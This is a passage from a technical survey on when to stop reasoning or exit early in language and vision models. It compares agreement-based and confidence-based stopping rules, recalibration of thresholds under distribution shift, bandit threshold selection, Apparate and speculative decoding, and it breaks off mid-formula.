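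When the rule required 12 matching answers, it stopped on 216 answers that the model would have abandoned. In 155 cases the model would have corrected a wrong answer, and in 45 it would have swapped one wrong answer for another. In the other 16, stopping saved a right answer that the model would have lost through overthinking. Some imbalance is expected because most chains end correctly, which gives early stopping more chances to prevent a right final answer than a wrong one. Chains that ran out of tokens are missing from these counts because they have no final output. Counting them as wrong raises the number of right answers saved from 16 to 57, still far below the 155 corrections that stopping prevented.

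### Confidence as the stopping signal

Mo and colleagues ran the same test on DEER to check that it was possible to pass the gates. DEER, which checks the model's confidence at turning points such as "Wait", passed all three. With a confidence threshold of 0.995, it lost 0.33 points of accuracy and saved 28.2% of the tokens. It also passed on two models that had not been used to choose the thresholds.

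DEER differs from the agreement rules in what it measures and in where it measures it. Mo and colleagues changed one at a time:

| Signal | Where the rule checks | Most tokens saved within a one-point loss | Accuracy change when saving 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Mo and colleagues' own schedules | 0.2% | −6.2 points |
| Agreement | DEER's turning points | 3.9% | −10.2 |
| Confidence | Mo and colleagues' own schedules | 13.9% | −3.1 |
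| Confidence | DEER's turning points | 28.3% | +0.1 |

Moving the agreement rules to DEER's turning points saved a little more within the one-point limit, but increased the accuracy loss at a 20% saving even further. Replacing agreement with confidence helped in both places.

DEER still depends on a well-chosen threshold. Lowering it from 0.995 to 0.97 raised the accuracy loss to 2.75 points, and at 0.90 the loss was 11.4 points. In Yang and colleagues' own tests on 11 models and 10 benchmarks, DEER shortened reasoning by 19.1% to 80.1% on average and improved accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), however, reports that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers. On MATH-500, stopping when the model chose to end its own reasoning after a trial answer was more accurate than relying on the confidence score.

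Nguyen and colleagues found a much smaller difference between stopping on confidence and stopping on agreement. On mathematics and science questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 80.2% with full reasoning, 68.6% with DEER and 65.6% with Liu and Wang's agreement method. For R1-Qwen3-8B, the scores were 76.6%, 72.7% and 72.1%. Mo and colleagues chose DEER's thresholds on problems similar to those in their final test, which may be why DEER did so much better in that test. With an unsuitable threshold, stopping on confidence can lose nearly as much accuracy as stopping on agreement.

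### Agreement after the reasoning becomes repetitive

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* uses a system called PUMA, which checks whether answers agree only after the model has stopped making progress. A small language model compares each reasoning step with the one before it and flags steps that add nothing new. PUMA prompts for a trial answer only after a step is flagged. It stops the reasoning if the model's confidence exceeds 0.98, the answer is the same at the next flagged step, and confidence has not dropped by more than 0.03. A fallback rule ends long, repetitive chains.

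Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA saved 26.2% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy on average. For R1-Qwen-7B it saved 35.6%, and accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.2%. All of that rise came from two AIME sets of 30 problems each, so it may be due to chance. Liu and Wang's agreement method saved 81.9% on the same model, but its accuracy was only 35.1%.

The researchers then removed parts of PUMA one at a time. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points without the check for repetitive steps, 2.9 points without the agreement check, and 6.5 points without the confidence check. This suggests that agreement helps somewhat when other signals control when the system uses it.

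PUMA's own thresholds do not suit every task. The researchers raised the similarity threshold from 0.35 to 0.50 for programming problems. When Nguyen and colleagues tested PUMA with its original detector, accuracy on mathematics and science fell from 82.4% to 79.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 80.2% to 65.1% for Qwen3.5-4B.

### How much the failed gates prove

Mo and colleagues' gates were strict, and the result depended on a few problems. The development set had only six AIME problems for each model and seed, but each of the 18 combinations counted equally in the overall score. One extra mistake on an AIME problem therefore lowered that score by $\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{1}{18}$, or 0.93 points, nearly all of the one-point loss that the conservative gate allowed. When they weighted all problems equally instead, the best rule within that limit saved 9.1% of the tokens, just short of the required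 10%.

The choice of problems mattered too. On the training set, 478 rules passed the conservative gate, and 364 of those also passed on the test set. None passed on the development set. With a different random division of the problems, the same experiment might have produced a rule that seemed to work. The comparison with DEER is firmer evidence. On the training and development sets together, at a 28% saving, the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points and DEER lost 0.5.

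An operator with a looser target might accept self-consensus. Waiting for 12 matching answers saved 32% of the tokens and lost 155 correct answers in 3,420 chains. This lost-correct rate of 4.5% is within the 5% limit that Dong and colleagues used for their learned stopping rules. But most of these chains come from MATH-500, and the rate would probably be higher on a harder mix of problems.

All the problems were from competition mathematics, with short answers that a program can check. Results could differ for code and open-ended questions, where it is also harder to tell whether two answers match. The 3,520 rules used only agreement between answers, and the request for an answer was always worded the same way. Mo and colleagues suggest requiring the answers from two wordings to agree, which would be hard to meet early in a chain and easy late in it, but they have not tested this.

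### Agreement with the final output is a different comparison

Interim answers can agree with one another and still differ from the final output. In the cosine problem, the 27 interim answers of 0 agree, but the final output is −24/25. An audit would have exposed the mistake by letting the chain run to its end, as Mo and colleagues did with every chain to find the 216 bad stops.

So the experiment is evidence against using self-consensus to decide when to stop, but not against using the final output to measure how often stopping goes wrong. An operator could also use the final output to calibrate a self-consensus rule. Based on the table of window lengths, a 5% limit on disagreement would require 16 matching answers and give a saving of 23.5%, with no margin for sampling error. If the traffic changed, new audits would show whether 16 was still enough.

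Agreement with the final output can also help train a better stopping signal. Besides their self-consensus rule, Liu and Wang trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer had settled on the final one. They trained it on other questions from the same benchmark, without using correct answers. R1-Qwen-32B scored 90.0% on MATH-500 when stopped by this network, compared with 91.0% with full reasoning and 55.0% with self-consensus. The network saved 17.2% of the tokens, while self-consensus saved 74.7%.

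ESTAR's classifier likewise predicts whether stopping now would preserve the final answer. Its inputs include how often the interim answer has changed, so it uses self-consensus, but it learns from final outputs how much weight to give that signal. Wang and colleagues kept its threshold at 0.9 on every benchmark. With Qwen3-8B, it roughly halved the length of the reasoning on MATH-500, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.2%. On GPQA-Diamond, which was not in its training data, it shortened the reasoning by 56%, and accuracy fell from 60.1% to 59.5%.

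## Adapting from inputs and confidence alone

When a system exits early, it never computes the final output, so the operator can't compare that output with the answer served. The operator still has the input and the confidence scores computed before the exit, and several methods reset a threshold from these alone. These methods need no labels and no extra computation on the new traffic, but they rely on hard-to-check assumptions about how that traffic relates to the reference set.

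### Weighting the reference set

Reweighting the reference queries, one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' remedies for a shift, requires a weight for each of them. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) uses the density ratio,

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)},$$

which is how many times as common such an input is in the new traffic as in the reference set.

Suppose the reference set has three short questions and two long ones. For each, the operator has run the full model and recorded the highest score at which an early answer differed from the final output, as Schuster and colleagues did. The system exits when its score exceeds the threshold, so any threshold at or above the recorded score prevents a disagreement on that question. Short questions have fallen from 60% to 20% of traffic, so each gets a weight of 1/3. Long questions have risen from 40% to 80%,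 so each gets a weight of 2. The next question is long.

| Question | Recorded score | Running share, equal weights | $w(x)$ | Running share, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.30 | 17% | 1/3 | 5% |
| Short | 0.45 | 33% | 1/3 | 10% |
| Short | 0.60 | 50% | 1/3 | 14% |
| Long | 0.75 | 67% | 2 | 43% |
| Long | 0.90 | 83% | 2 | 71% |
| New question | unknown | 100% | 2 | 100% |

The new question has no recorded score, so the rule treats it as the worst case and puts it last. With only five reference questions, the target has to be loose, say 40% disagreement. The threshold is then the first score at which the running share reaches 60%, which is 0.75 with equal weights and 0.90 with the density ratios. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that, in general, the threshold rises when difficult inputs gain weight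 and falls when easy ones do.

The assumption that each kind of question behaves as before is easier to defend for agreement than for correctness. Whether an early answer matches the final output depends only on the input and the model, so the chance of disagreement on a given input can't change while the model stays the same. But in practice the operator compares features such as length or topic instead of whole questions. If long questions are now also harder, the weights correct for their number but not their difficulty.

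Weighting also makes the threshold less certain, because a few heavily weighted queries largely determine it. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) mentions a common rule of thumb for how many equally weighted queries the set is still worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

For the five questions this is $25/8.33$, or 3.

High-probability guarantees can weaken much more. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the ratio is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 everywhere else. The region's share of queries therefore grew from about one in 2,000 to one in 100. Any bound that scales with the largest ratio effectively divides the size of the reference set by 21, whereas the rule of thumb reduces it by only about 16%.

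### Inputs missing from the reference set

To estimate the density ratio from unlabelled inputs, the operator can train a classifier to tell reference inputs from an equal number of new ones. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Suppose customers start writing in Chinese and the reference set is entirely in English. The denominator of $w(x)$ is zero for these queries, so the ratio is infinite. If the operator knew this, the weighted rule would respond safely by running the system in full. In the example above, this happens once a new query's weight exceeds 3.3, because the query then makes up more than 40% of the total weight and no threshold meets the target.

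An estimated ratio may give no such protection. A classifier that receives only the length of each question would give a long Chinese question the same weight as a long English one. The system would then apply the threshold of 0.90 to the Chinese question, with no evidence about how early exits behave in Chinese. In Kaplan's measurements, Chinese text needed a far higher threshold than arithmetic, so the threshold could be badly wrong for Chinese questions.

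The ratio can also grow without limit where the reference set has some data. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, give the example of reference inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and new inputs with density $-\log x$. The ratio is 6.9 at $x=0.001$ and goes to infinity as $x$ approaches 0. To handle this, they compare the new distribution with a mixture of the old and the new. With an equal mixture, this relative ratio can't exceed 2, which makes it easier to estimate. They then cap the estimate and convert it back to an ordinary density ratio.

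Liu and colleagues designed this for fitting regression models, but a cap would involve the same trade-off when setting a threshold. It keeps a few reference queries from dominating the choice of threshold, but it undercounts inputs that have become much more common. If early exit fails mainly on those inputs, the threshold will be too low.

### Comparing confidence on old and new data

In *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples*, Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) adjust a threshold by comparing the model's confidence on new inputs with its confidence on the reference set. They study conformal predictors, which return a set of possible classes instead of a single answer. A simple conformal predictor includes every class whose probability passes a cutoff, and the operator chooses the cutoff so that the set contains the correct class for,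 say, 90% of reference images. When they calibrated such predictors on ImageNet photographs and applied them to sketches of the same kinds of objects, the sets contained the correct class only 64% of the time with one method and 38% with two others.

Their remedy, QTC, looks for a stricter coverage target on the reference images that would produce the desired 90% coverage on the new ones. Suppose 10% of the new images have a confidence below 0.30, but only 3% of the reference images do. QTC takes 3% as one estimate of the error rate to aim for on the reference images. It makes a second estimate from the most confident images, which is 4% if 10% of reference images have a confidence above 0.98 but only 4% of new ones do. QTC uses the lower estimate, 3%, so it recalibrates on the labelled reference images for 97% coverage and applies the resulting cutoff to the new images.

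This almost closed the coverage gap on several natural shifts, including one to unfamiliar breeds of the same animals. Yilmaz and Heckel note that the alternative, calibrating for the worst shift within some range, produces needlessly large sets whenever the actual shift is milder.

QTC works if confidence falls with accuracy. Yilmaz and Heckel prove that it succeeds for one simple model of shift, and say that in general no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled data. If the classifier is as confident on the new images as on the old ones, both estimates stay at 10% and the cutoff doesn't change, no matter how many answers are wrong. If the classifier is more confident on the new images, the cutoff can become looser.

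An operator could adapt QTC to early exit by using final outputs as the labels on the reference set. It would probably help less there, because a fixed exit threshold already lets fewer queries out early when confidence falls, which partly protects the system. QTC can't detect the dangerous shift, where confidence stays high while early answers get worse.

### Correcting for a new mix of classes

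*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) handles label shift like covariate shift, with weights based on how common each class has become. For a yes-or-no decision, the operator can instead correct the threshold directly. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, starts from the likelihood ratio

$$q(x)=\frac{p(x\mid \text{sick})}{p(x\mid \text{healthy})},$$

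which does not depend on how many patients are sick. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best rule is to classify a patient as sick when $q(x)>(1-\pi)/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of patients who are sick. At 3% the threshold is 32.3, and at 12% it is 7.3. A patient with a ratio of 10 has a 24% chance of being sick in the first situation and a 58% chance in the second, so the decision changes although the evidence does not.

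The operator must still estimate $\pi$ without labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola's method, usually called BBSE, does this using the classifier's known error rates. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones on the reference set, and now flags 19.6% of all patients. Solving $0.9\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.196$ gives $\pi=12\%$. The method needs enough unlabelled cases to estimate the flagged share.

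Alsulaimawi's system, OBIL, updates its estimate of $\pi$ after every case. An update that counted the model's confident decisions as labels could preserve a mistake, because these pseudo-labels depend on the current estimate, which also sets the threshold. Suppose the true share has risen to 12%, the estimate is still 3%, and a pseudo-label requires 90% probability. A patient then counts as healthy if $q(x)$ is below 3.6, but as sick only if it is above 291. With the right estimate, 66 would be enough. Few of the newly sick patients reach 291, so the estimate stays low and the threshold stays too high.

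OBIL limits how far the estimate can move in one step. It also mixes in a signal, the share of recent cases with $q(x)$ above 1, that does not depend on the current estimate. Alsulaimawi argues that the estimate then settles close to the true share, but the proof treats the signal as nearly equal to $\pi$. If 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones have a ratio above 1, and 3% of patients are sick, the signal is 12.4%. This bias remains even if the model's likelihood ratios are perfect, though the BBSE calculation would remove it.

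OBIL nevertheless did well in simulations. Alsulaimawi tested it on datasets of yeast proteins and mammograms, making the rare class a quarter as common as in training. The measure was F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the system flags. OBIL scored 0.48 on the yeast data and 0.68 on the mammograms, while BBSE scored 0.42 and 0.61. When the rare class jumped from 3% to 12% of a stream, OBIL's estimate took about 30 to 50 cases to catch up.

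These tests changed the class mix by resampling, which leaves the inputs within each class unchanged, as the method assumes. Adding noise to the inputs lowered F1 on the mammograms from 0.82 to 0.61, and more noise lowered it below 0.35. OBIL also did worse than BBSE once the model's calibration error reached about 0.20. After temperature scaling, the DomainNet network's calibration error was about that high or higher on unfamiliar kinds of image, so a shift in the inputs could plausibly raise a model's calibration error to that level.

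### Thresholds as the arms of a bandit

Another approach is to try different thresholds on live traffic and keep the one that earns the highest reward. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate threshold is an arm, and each query is one play. The ideal reward would be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the cost of the computation. Since nobody knows which answers are correct, Bajpai and Hanawal (2024), in *CEEBERT*, put confidence in the place of correctness:

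$$r(\lambda)=(C_i-C_1)-\mu\,o_i.$$

Here $i$ is the layer at which the query exits under threshold $\lambda$, $C_i$ is the confidence at that layer, $C_1$ is the confidence at the first layer, $o_i$ is the cost of reaching layer $i$, and $\mu$ is the weight on that cost. In the experiments, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the cost of running the whole network is 1.

If a 12-layer network has a confidence of 0.60 on a query at layer 1, stopping at layer 3 with a confidence of 0.90 gives a reward of $0.30-0.125=0.175$, where the subtracted term is a penalty for depth. Continuing to layer 9 for a confidence of 0.95 gives $0.35-0.375=-0.025$. The first-layer confidence doesn't depend on the threshold, so the best threshold on average is the one that maximizes the average of exit confidence minus the depth penalty.

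CeeBERT, their algorithm, works as follows:

1. It uses each of ten thresholds once and records the rewards.
2. Before each later query, it takes every threshold's average reward so far and adds a bonus, $\gamma\sqrt{\ln t/N(\lambda)}$, where $t$ counts the queries and $N(\lambda)$ counts the uses of that threshold.
3. It picks the threshold with the highest total and runs the query until the confidence reaches that threshold or the layers run out.
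4. It updates the average for that threshold and moves on.

The bonus makes the algorithm more likely to retry thresholds it has rarely used. After 1,000 queries with $\gamma=1$, the bonus is 0.83 for a threshold used 10 times and 0.13 for one used 400 times.

Bajpai and Hanawal trained the language model BERT, with an exit at each layer, on one dataset. They then fed it unlabeled examples in random order from another dataset for the same type of task. They report the median of five runs. The next table compares CeeBERT with ElasticBERT, which keeps the confidence threshold chosen on the training data. Speedup is based on the number of layers used.

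| Stream | Accuracy of full BERT | CeeBERT | ElasticBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 83.3% | −2.3 points, 2.95× | −2.6 points, 2.51× |
| Yelp reviews | 77.8% | −2.4, 3.15× | −3.2, 2.95× |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 80.2% | −0.8, 2.63× | −1.3, 2.32× |
| SciTail science statements | 79.1% | +0.2, 1.78× | 0.0, 1.49× |
| QQP question pairs | 71.5% | +0.1, 2.15× | −0.3, 1.80× |

Bajpai and Hanawal compared CeeBERT with eight other early-exit methods, and it was faster than all of them and at least as accurate. They say the model was less confident on the review streams than on its training data, so the old thresholds made it compute more than necessary. These results provide little evidence about shifts that make a model overconfident.

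In *CAPEEN* (2024), Bajpai and Hanawal apply the same reward to image captioning, choosing a threshold for each word so that the system can adapt to blurred or noisy images. The reward includes only the confidence and computation for the current word, so it doesn't measure how one bad exit can harm the rest of the caption.

### Learning from disagreement between exits

Narayan and colleagues avoid confidence altogether. In their algorithm, UEE-UCB, the arms are the exits themselves, and the reward for exit $k$ is

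$$r_k=\Pr(\hat y_1\ne\hat y_k)-(c_k-c_1),$$

where $c_k$ is the cost of reaching that exit. An exit earns credit for disagreeing with the first exit, which makes sense under strong dominance, since every such disagreement is then a correction.

The algorithm sends the first query through the entire network. For each subsequent query, it chooses an exit in advance, using average rewards and a bonus as CeeBERT does. It then compares the prediction at the first exit with the prediction at each later exit the query reaches. A query that goes to the fourth exit therefore also updates the estimates for the second and third. Every query can provide feedback on some exits without a final output.

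Narayan and colleagues trained a 12-layer model on short excerpts from film reviews, then streamed IMDb and Yelp reviews through it in 20 random orders. With four exits, UEE-UCB classified 80.7% of IMDb reviews correctly using a quarter of the full computation, compared with 84.6% for the last exit. With eight exits, its accuracy on Yelp was 50.0%, which is chance level, compared with 77.7% for the last exit and 69.8% for choosing exits at random.

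The form of the reward suggests how the many violations of strong dominance in those reviews could do so much damage. On average, the algorithm used 17% of the full network's computation, which corresponds to stopping after two layers. If two exits each guess at random, they disagree half the time, and the reward counts every disagreement as an improvement, so the later exit can look excellent for very little extra computation. The algorithm did better when Narayan and colleagues removed the reviews that violated the assumption, but identifying those reviews requires labels.

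### Confidence multiplied by reliability

Bajpai and Hanawal later tried to make confidence itself more trustworthy. At the fourth layer of the model they tested on QNLI, a question-answering dataset, about 12% of samples had a probability above 0.7 on the wrong answer. Their algorithm UAT therefore adds a small network that scores how reliable each prediction is, from 0 to 1. They train it on labelled data together with the exits, penalising it for giving high scores to inputs with large errors and for trusting too few inputs overall. With $g_i$ for the reliability at layer $i$ and $\kappa$ for the cost per layer, the reward is

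$$r(\lambda)=C_i\,g_i-\kappa\,i,$$

and the system exits when $C_i\,g_i$ reaches the threshold. In one of their examples, the text to classify is "the under-7 crowd". The model has an average confidence of 0.91 in the wrong sentiment, but the reliability is only 0.05. The product is about 0.05, far below every candidate threshold, so the system keeps computing.

The derivation of UAT's reward multiplies the model's confidence by the reliability score, as if the system sampled its answer from the model's probabilities, but the system serves the most probable class. If a model is right on 80% of the inputs where its confidence is 0.8, an accurate reliability score is also 0.8, so their product, 0.64, counts the same uncertainty twice. The reward is therefore better read as a conservative score than as an estimate of accuracy.

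Bajpai and Hanawal summarise UAT's results as a speedup of 1.70 to 2.10 times with a performance drop under 2%. The table shows some individual results. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 measure overlap with human-written text, and reciprocal rank measures how high the model ranks the right reply. Each speedup in the table is one model's average over several tasks.

| Task | Measure | Full model | UAT | Speedup |
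|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Accuracy | 95.2 | 95.8 | 1.85× |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | ROUGE-L | 48.8 | 48.1 | 2.10× |
| Image captions (COCO) | BLEU-4 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 1.72× |
| Visual dialogue (VisDial) | Reciprocal rank | 45.9 | 42.9 | 1.72× |

On visual dialogue, UAT's score fell three points, or 6.5% of the full model's score, exceeding the 2% limit. UAT still did better on this task than the other early-exit methods, including CALM and the fixed-threshold method of Jazbec and colleagues.

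Bajpai and Hanawal simulated a shift by adding noise to the COCO images. At the highest noise level, the full model scored 36.4 on BLEU-4. UAT scored 35.0 with a 1.81x speedup, while Jazbec and colleagues' method, which fixes its threshold in advance, scored 32.7 with a 1.68x speedup. Across the three noise levels, UAT scored 1.4 to 1.8 points below the full model, a loss of about 4% at each level. UAT also missed its own target on the SamSum summaries, where its performance gap was 1.5% against a limit of 1%. The fixed-threshold method's gap was 4.2%.

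A further test on SamSum partly separates the effect of adapting the threshold from that of the reliability score. With confidence minus cost as the reward, which is essentially CeeBERT's, the bandit scored 44.8 with a speedup of 1.70 times. CALM, which uses a fixed threshold, scored 46.7 at the same speed. When the reward also included reliability, the bandit scored 48.1 and the speedup rose to 1.98. So on this task, adapting by confidence alone did worse than not adapting, and the improvement came from the reliability score. However, the test involved no deliberate shift, and adaptation could matter more when there is one.

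### Low regret on the wrong reward

The theory behind these algorithms concerns regret, the total reward that an algorithm gives up compared with always playing the best arm. For CeeBERT, a theorem shows that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so the average regret per query shrinks towards zero. But the reward is confidence minus cost and doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so the theorem shows only that CeeBERT finds the threshold with the highest proxy reward.

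Suppose a 12-layer network has two candidate thresholds and running all the layers costs 0.2. On the original data, a threshold of 0.70 gives answers at layer 3 with an average confidence of 0.80, and 80% of them are right. A threshold of 0.95 gives answers at layer 9 with a confidence of 0.96, and 96% are right. The rewards are 0.75 and 0.81, so the bandit correctly chooses 0.95. Then a shift makes the early layers overconfident:

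| After the shift | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Average exit layer | 3 | 9 |
| Cost | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Average confidence | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Confidence minus cost | **0.87** | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 85% |
| Accuracy minus cost | 0.60 | **0.70** |

The bandit now moves to a threshold of 0.70. Over 10,000 queries, this produces about 2,000 more wrong answers than a threshold of 0.95 would, even though the average regret per query approaches zero, consistent with the theorem. More data would only reinforce the bandit's choice of the wrong threshold.

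An accurate reliability score would prevent this. If the score fell to 0.65 at layer 3 and 0.85 at layer 9, matching the true accuracy, the rewards would be 0.55 and 0.67, and the bandit would keep the threshold at 0.95. If the score stayed at 0.95 for both layers, the rewards would be 0.82 and 0.77, and the bandit would again choose a threshold of 0.70. UAT's guarantee assumes that the score is accurate, so it does not cover the second case.

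UAT's design gives reason to expect such failures, because its reliability network receives only the class probabilities and the layer number. In a task with two classes, any two inputs with the same prediction and confidence at a given layer get the same reliability score, even if one resembles the training data and the other is unlike anything in it. The network can learn to correct overconfidence already present in training, but it cannot detect a new kind that produces the same probabilities.

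In their experiments, Bajpai and Hanawal penalize depth much less than this example does. Running the whole network lowers the reward by only 0.01, so a shallow threshold earns a higher reward than a deeper one only if their average scores are nearly equal. This gives some protection against overconfidence, but it also makes thresholds hard to tell apart. They prove that a threshold whose reward is $\Delta$ below the best is used at most $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ times in a stream of $T$ queries. For 10,000 queries and a difference of 0.01, that limit is about 740,000, so it does not restrict how often the worse threshold is used.

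CeeBERT and UAT would also have trouble with gradual change, because they average each threshold's rewards over the whole stream. The tests of CeeBERT didn't measure this, since their streams were randomly shuffled and the distribution stayed the same after the start. Suppose a threshold has averaged a reward of 0.80 over 10,000 uses when a shift reduces its reward to 0.60, while another threshold earns a steady 0.70. Ignoring the exploration bonus, the first threshold's average takes another 10,000 queries to fall to 0.70. Giving recent rewards more weight, as OBIL does when estimating the class mix, would shorten this delay but make the choice of threshold noisier.

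CeeBERT and UAT already produce some of the evidence they need, but they keep only the reward. Their candidate thresholds include 1.0, which sends nearly every query to the last layer. They choose the threshold before processing the query, so these full runs don't favour hard queries the way an ordinary early-exit log does. In a classifier, each full run shows what every lower threshold would have served and whether it matches the final output. If the final output in the two-threshold example is right on 85% of queries, the answers served at 0.70 must differ from it on at least 20%, and a few dozen full runs would probably reveal a problem of that size.

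## Systems that always compute the final output

Some systems give the user an early answer but still run every query to the end, so they have the final output a moment later. They can then count how often the two answers differ on live traffic instead of estimating this from confidence.

### Apparate

*Apparate* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) is a system of this kind for models that classify images or text and models that generate text. For classification, it adds small classifiers, called exits, at many points in the model without changing the original weights. It trains the exits to reproduce the model's own output, so it needs no labels. When an exit is confident enough, Apparate releases that exit's answer immediately but still runs the query through to the last layer.

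In Apparate, a higher threshold allows more exits, the opposite of the thresholds described so far. Each answer has an error score, which is low when the exit is confident, and Apparate releases an answer if its score is below the exit's threshold. A threshold of 0 therefore allows no exits.

At every active exit, Apparate records the most probable answer and its error score, and it records the final output too. It does this for all queries, including those that an earlier exit has already answered. Here is a made-up record of four video frames, with error scores in brackets:

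| Frame | First exit | Second exit | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car (0.05) | car (0.02) | car |
| 2 | person (0.15) | person (0.04) | person |
| 3 | car (0.25) | person (0.12) | person |
| 4 | car (0.45) | car (0.30) | car |

With both thresholds at 0.2, frames 1 and 2 leave at the first exit, frame 3 leaves at the second, and all three answers match the final output. Raising the first threshold to 0.3 would make frame 3 leave at the first exit labeled as a car, which doesn't match the final output. Raising the second to 0.4 would let frame 4 leave at the second exit with an answer that does match. Apparate can calculate these results from the record without running the model again.

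It keeps a running average of agreement over the last 16 queries and resets the thresholds whenever this falls below the operator's limit, usually 99%. One disagreement in 16 already brings agreement down to 93.75%, so at this limit every disagreement triggers a reset. The search for new thresholds works as follows:

1. It sets every threshold to 0 and gives each exit a step of 0.1.
2. It tries raising each threshold by its step, one exit at a time, and uses the record to compute the agreement and the time saved.
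3. If a rise would break the limit, it halves that exit's step, down to a minimum of 0.01.
4. Among the rises that respect the limit, it keeps the one that saves the most extra time for each bit of agreement lost, and doubles that exit's step.
5. It repeats this until no threshold can rise any further.

The search takes 11.9 milliseconds on average, compared with 3.0 seconds for trying every combination on a grid, and its thresholds save almost as much time (within 3.8% of the best). It assumes that higher thresholds always reduce agreement. This can be false when a network's answer changes and then changes back, but the search checks each candidate against the record, so a false assumption can only make it miss some of the time savings.

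A window of 16 is far too small for a statistical guarantee. If the true disagreement rate were 17%, one window in twenty would contain no disagreements. Apparate instead relies on detecting the next disagreement quickly and resetting again.

### Apparate against fixed thresholds

The image workload was eight one-hour street videos, in which the models had to recognise people and cars. For text, Dai and colleagues turned Amazon and IMDb reviews into streams for sentiment analysis. They ordered the Amazon reviews by product category and reviewer, and fed in the IMDb reviews sentence by sentence. They measured accuracy on these tasks as agreement with the original model, so a score of 99% can include any number of mistakes that the early answer and the final output share.

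In a preliminary test, they compared continual resetting with thresholds chosen once:

| Thresholds | Video: agreement | Video: median time saved | Text: agreement | Text: median time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set once, on the first data | 84.5% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 73.6% |
| Set once, on a uniform sample | 90.3% | 64.2% | 87.7% | 69.4% |
| Reset continually | 98.6% | 43.5% | 98.3% | 26.6% |

The fixed thresholds saved more time because they released many answers that the full model would have changed. A large sample of a whole stream should give thresholds that hold on average, so part of the shortfall in the second row may come from searching many combinations with too little data.

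Dai and colleagues then compared the complete Apparate system with BranchyNet and DeeBERT, a text classifier with early exits, both using thresholds set once. Apparate's agreement was between 99.0% and 99.3% on every stream. BranchyNet's ranged from 76.1% to 99.9%, depending on the video and on whether all its exits shared one threshold. DeeBERT's ranged from 82.2% to 97.1%. A fixed threshold was therefore fine for some videos and very poor for others, and an operator without final outputs could not have told which videos were affected.

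Dai and colleagues also gave the older systems an unfair advantage by choosing the fixed thresholds on the test stream itself. They conclude that Apparate was still faster. The best results on video support this, with Apparate cutting the median response time by up to 88.6% and BranchyNet by 74.5%. On text, however, their table shows savings of up to 36.1% for DeeBERT and at most 14.7% for Apparate.

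Across all the classification models, Apparate reduced the median response time by 40.5–91.5% on video and 10.0–24.2% on text. The saving was smaller on text partly because one review does little to predict the next, whereas consecutive video frames look alike, so recent disagreements are a poorer guide to the right threshold for text. On the Amazon stream, the median saving was 65.4–78.5% below that of an ideal system that knew each query in advance, but only 4.9–17.2% below that of one that had to rely on past queries. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from the unpredictability of the stream, and a better search could not close it.

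### What the operator gives up

Apparate returns answers sooner, but the model still does all the computation it would have done without early exit, plus that of the added classifiers. Dai and colleagues accept this because serving systems process queries in batches, and keeping every query in its batch preserves throughput. By default, they allow the added classifiers to slow the slowest responses by at most 2%.

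This approach suits a video system that must react within milliseconds. With reasoning models, the aim is usually to pay for fewer tokens, which this approach would not achieve. On the ages problem from the first section, such a system could show the user the answer 109 after about half the reasoning, but the operator would still pay for all 1,060 tokens.

When a model generates text, computing each token requires every layer's results for the tokens before it. If a token exits early, Apparate postpones its remaining layers and runs them alongside those of the next token that doesn't exit. This cut the median time per token by 22.6–77.9%, though with T5, one of the language models tested, the slowest 5% of tokens took 2.6–8.4% longer. Apparate compares the tokens that exited early with the full model's tokens only up to the first mismatch, because later tokens build on the wrong one and any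 differences among them may not be evidence about the threshold.

### Speculative decoding

Apparate detects a wrong early answer only after sending it to the user, when it computes the final output. Speculative decoding checks each draft before releasing any of it. A fast drafter writes several tokens, and the full model then processes them all in one pass, which takes little longer than processing a single token. The system keeps the draft up to the first token that the full model would not have chosen, replaces that token with the full model's choice, discards the rest and starts a new draft.

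*Draft & Verify* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model to draft text and to check it. The model drafts with some of its layers switched off (about half of them worked best) and checks with all of them. In one example, the draft places Zurich in "north-central Switzerland", and the check replaces "Switzerland" with "part". If the full model always picks its most probable token, the text is identical to what it would have written alone, apart from rare rounding differences. If it samples tokens at random, a more elaborate acceptance rule keeps the probability of every possible text unchanged.

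The system also has to decide when to stop drafting, because one rejection wastes every draft token after it. Zhang and colleagues stop when the probability of the latest draft token falls below a threshold $\gamma$, and they adjust $\gamma$ after every check. Write $A_e$ for the share of draft tokens accepted in the latest round, $A$ for a running average of that share, and $a$ for the target. The rule is

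$$A\leftarrow \beta_1 A+(1-\beta_1)A_e,$$

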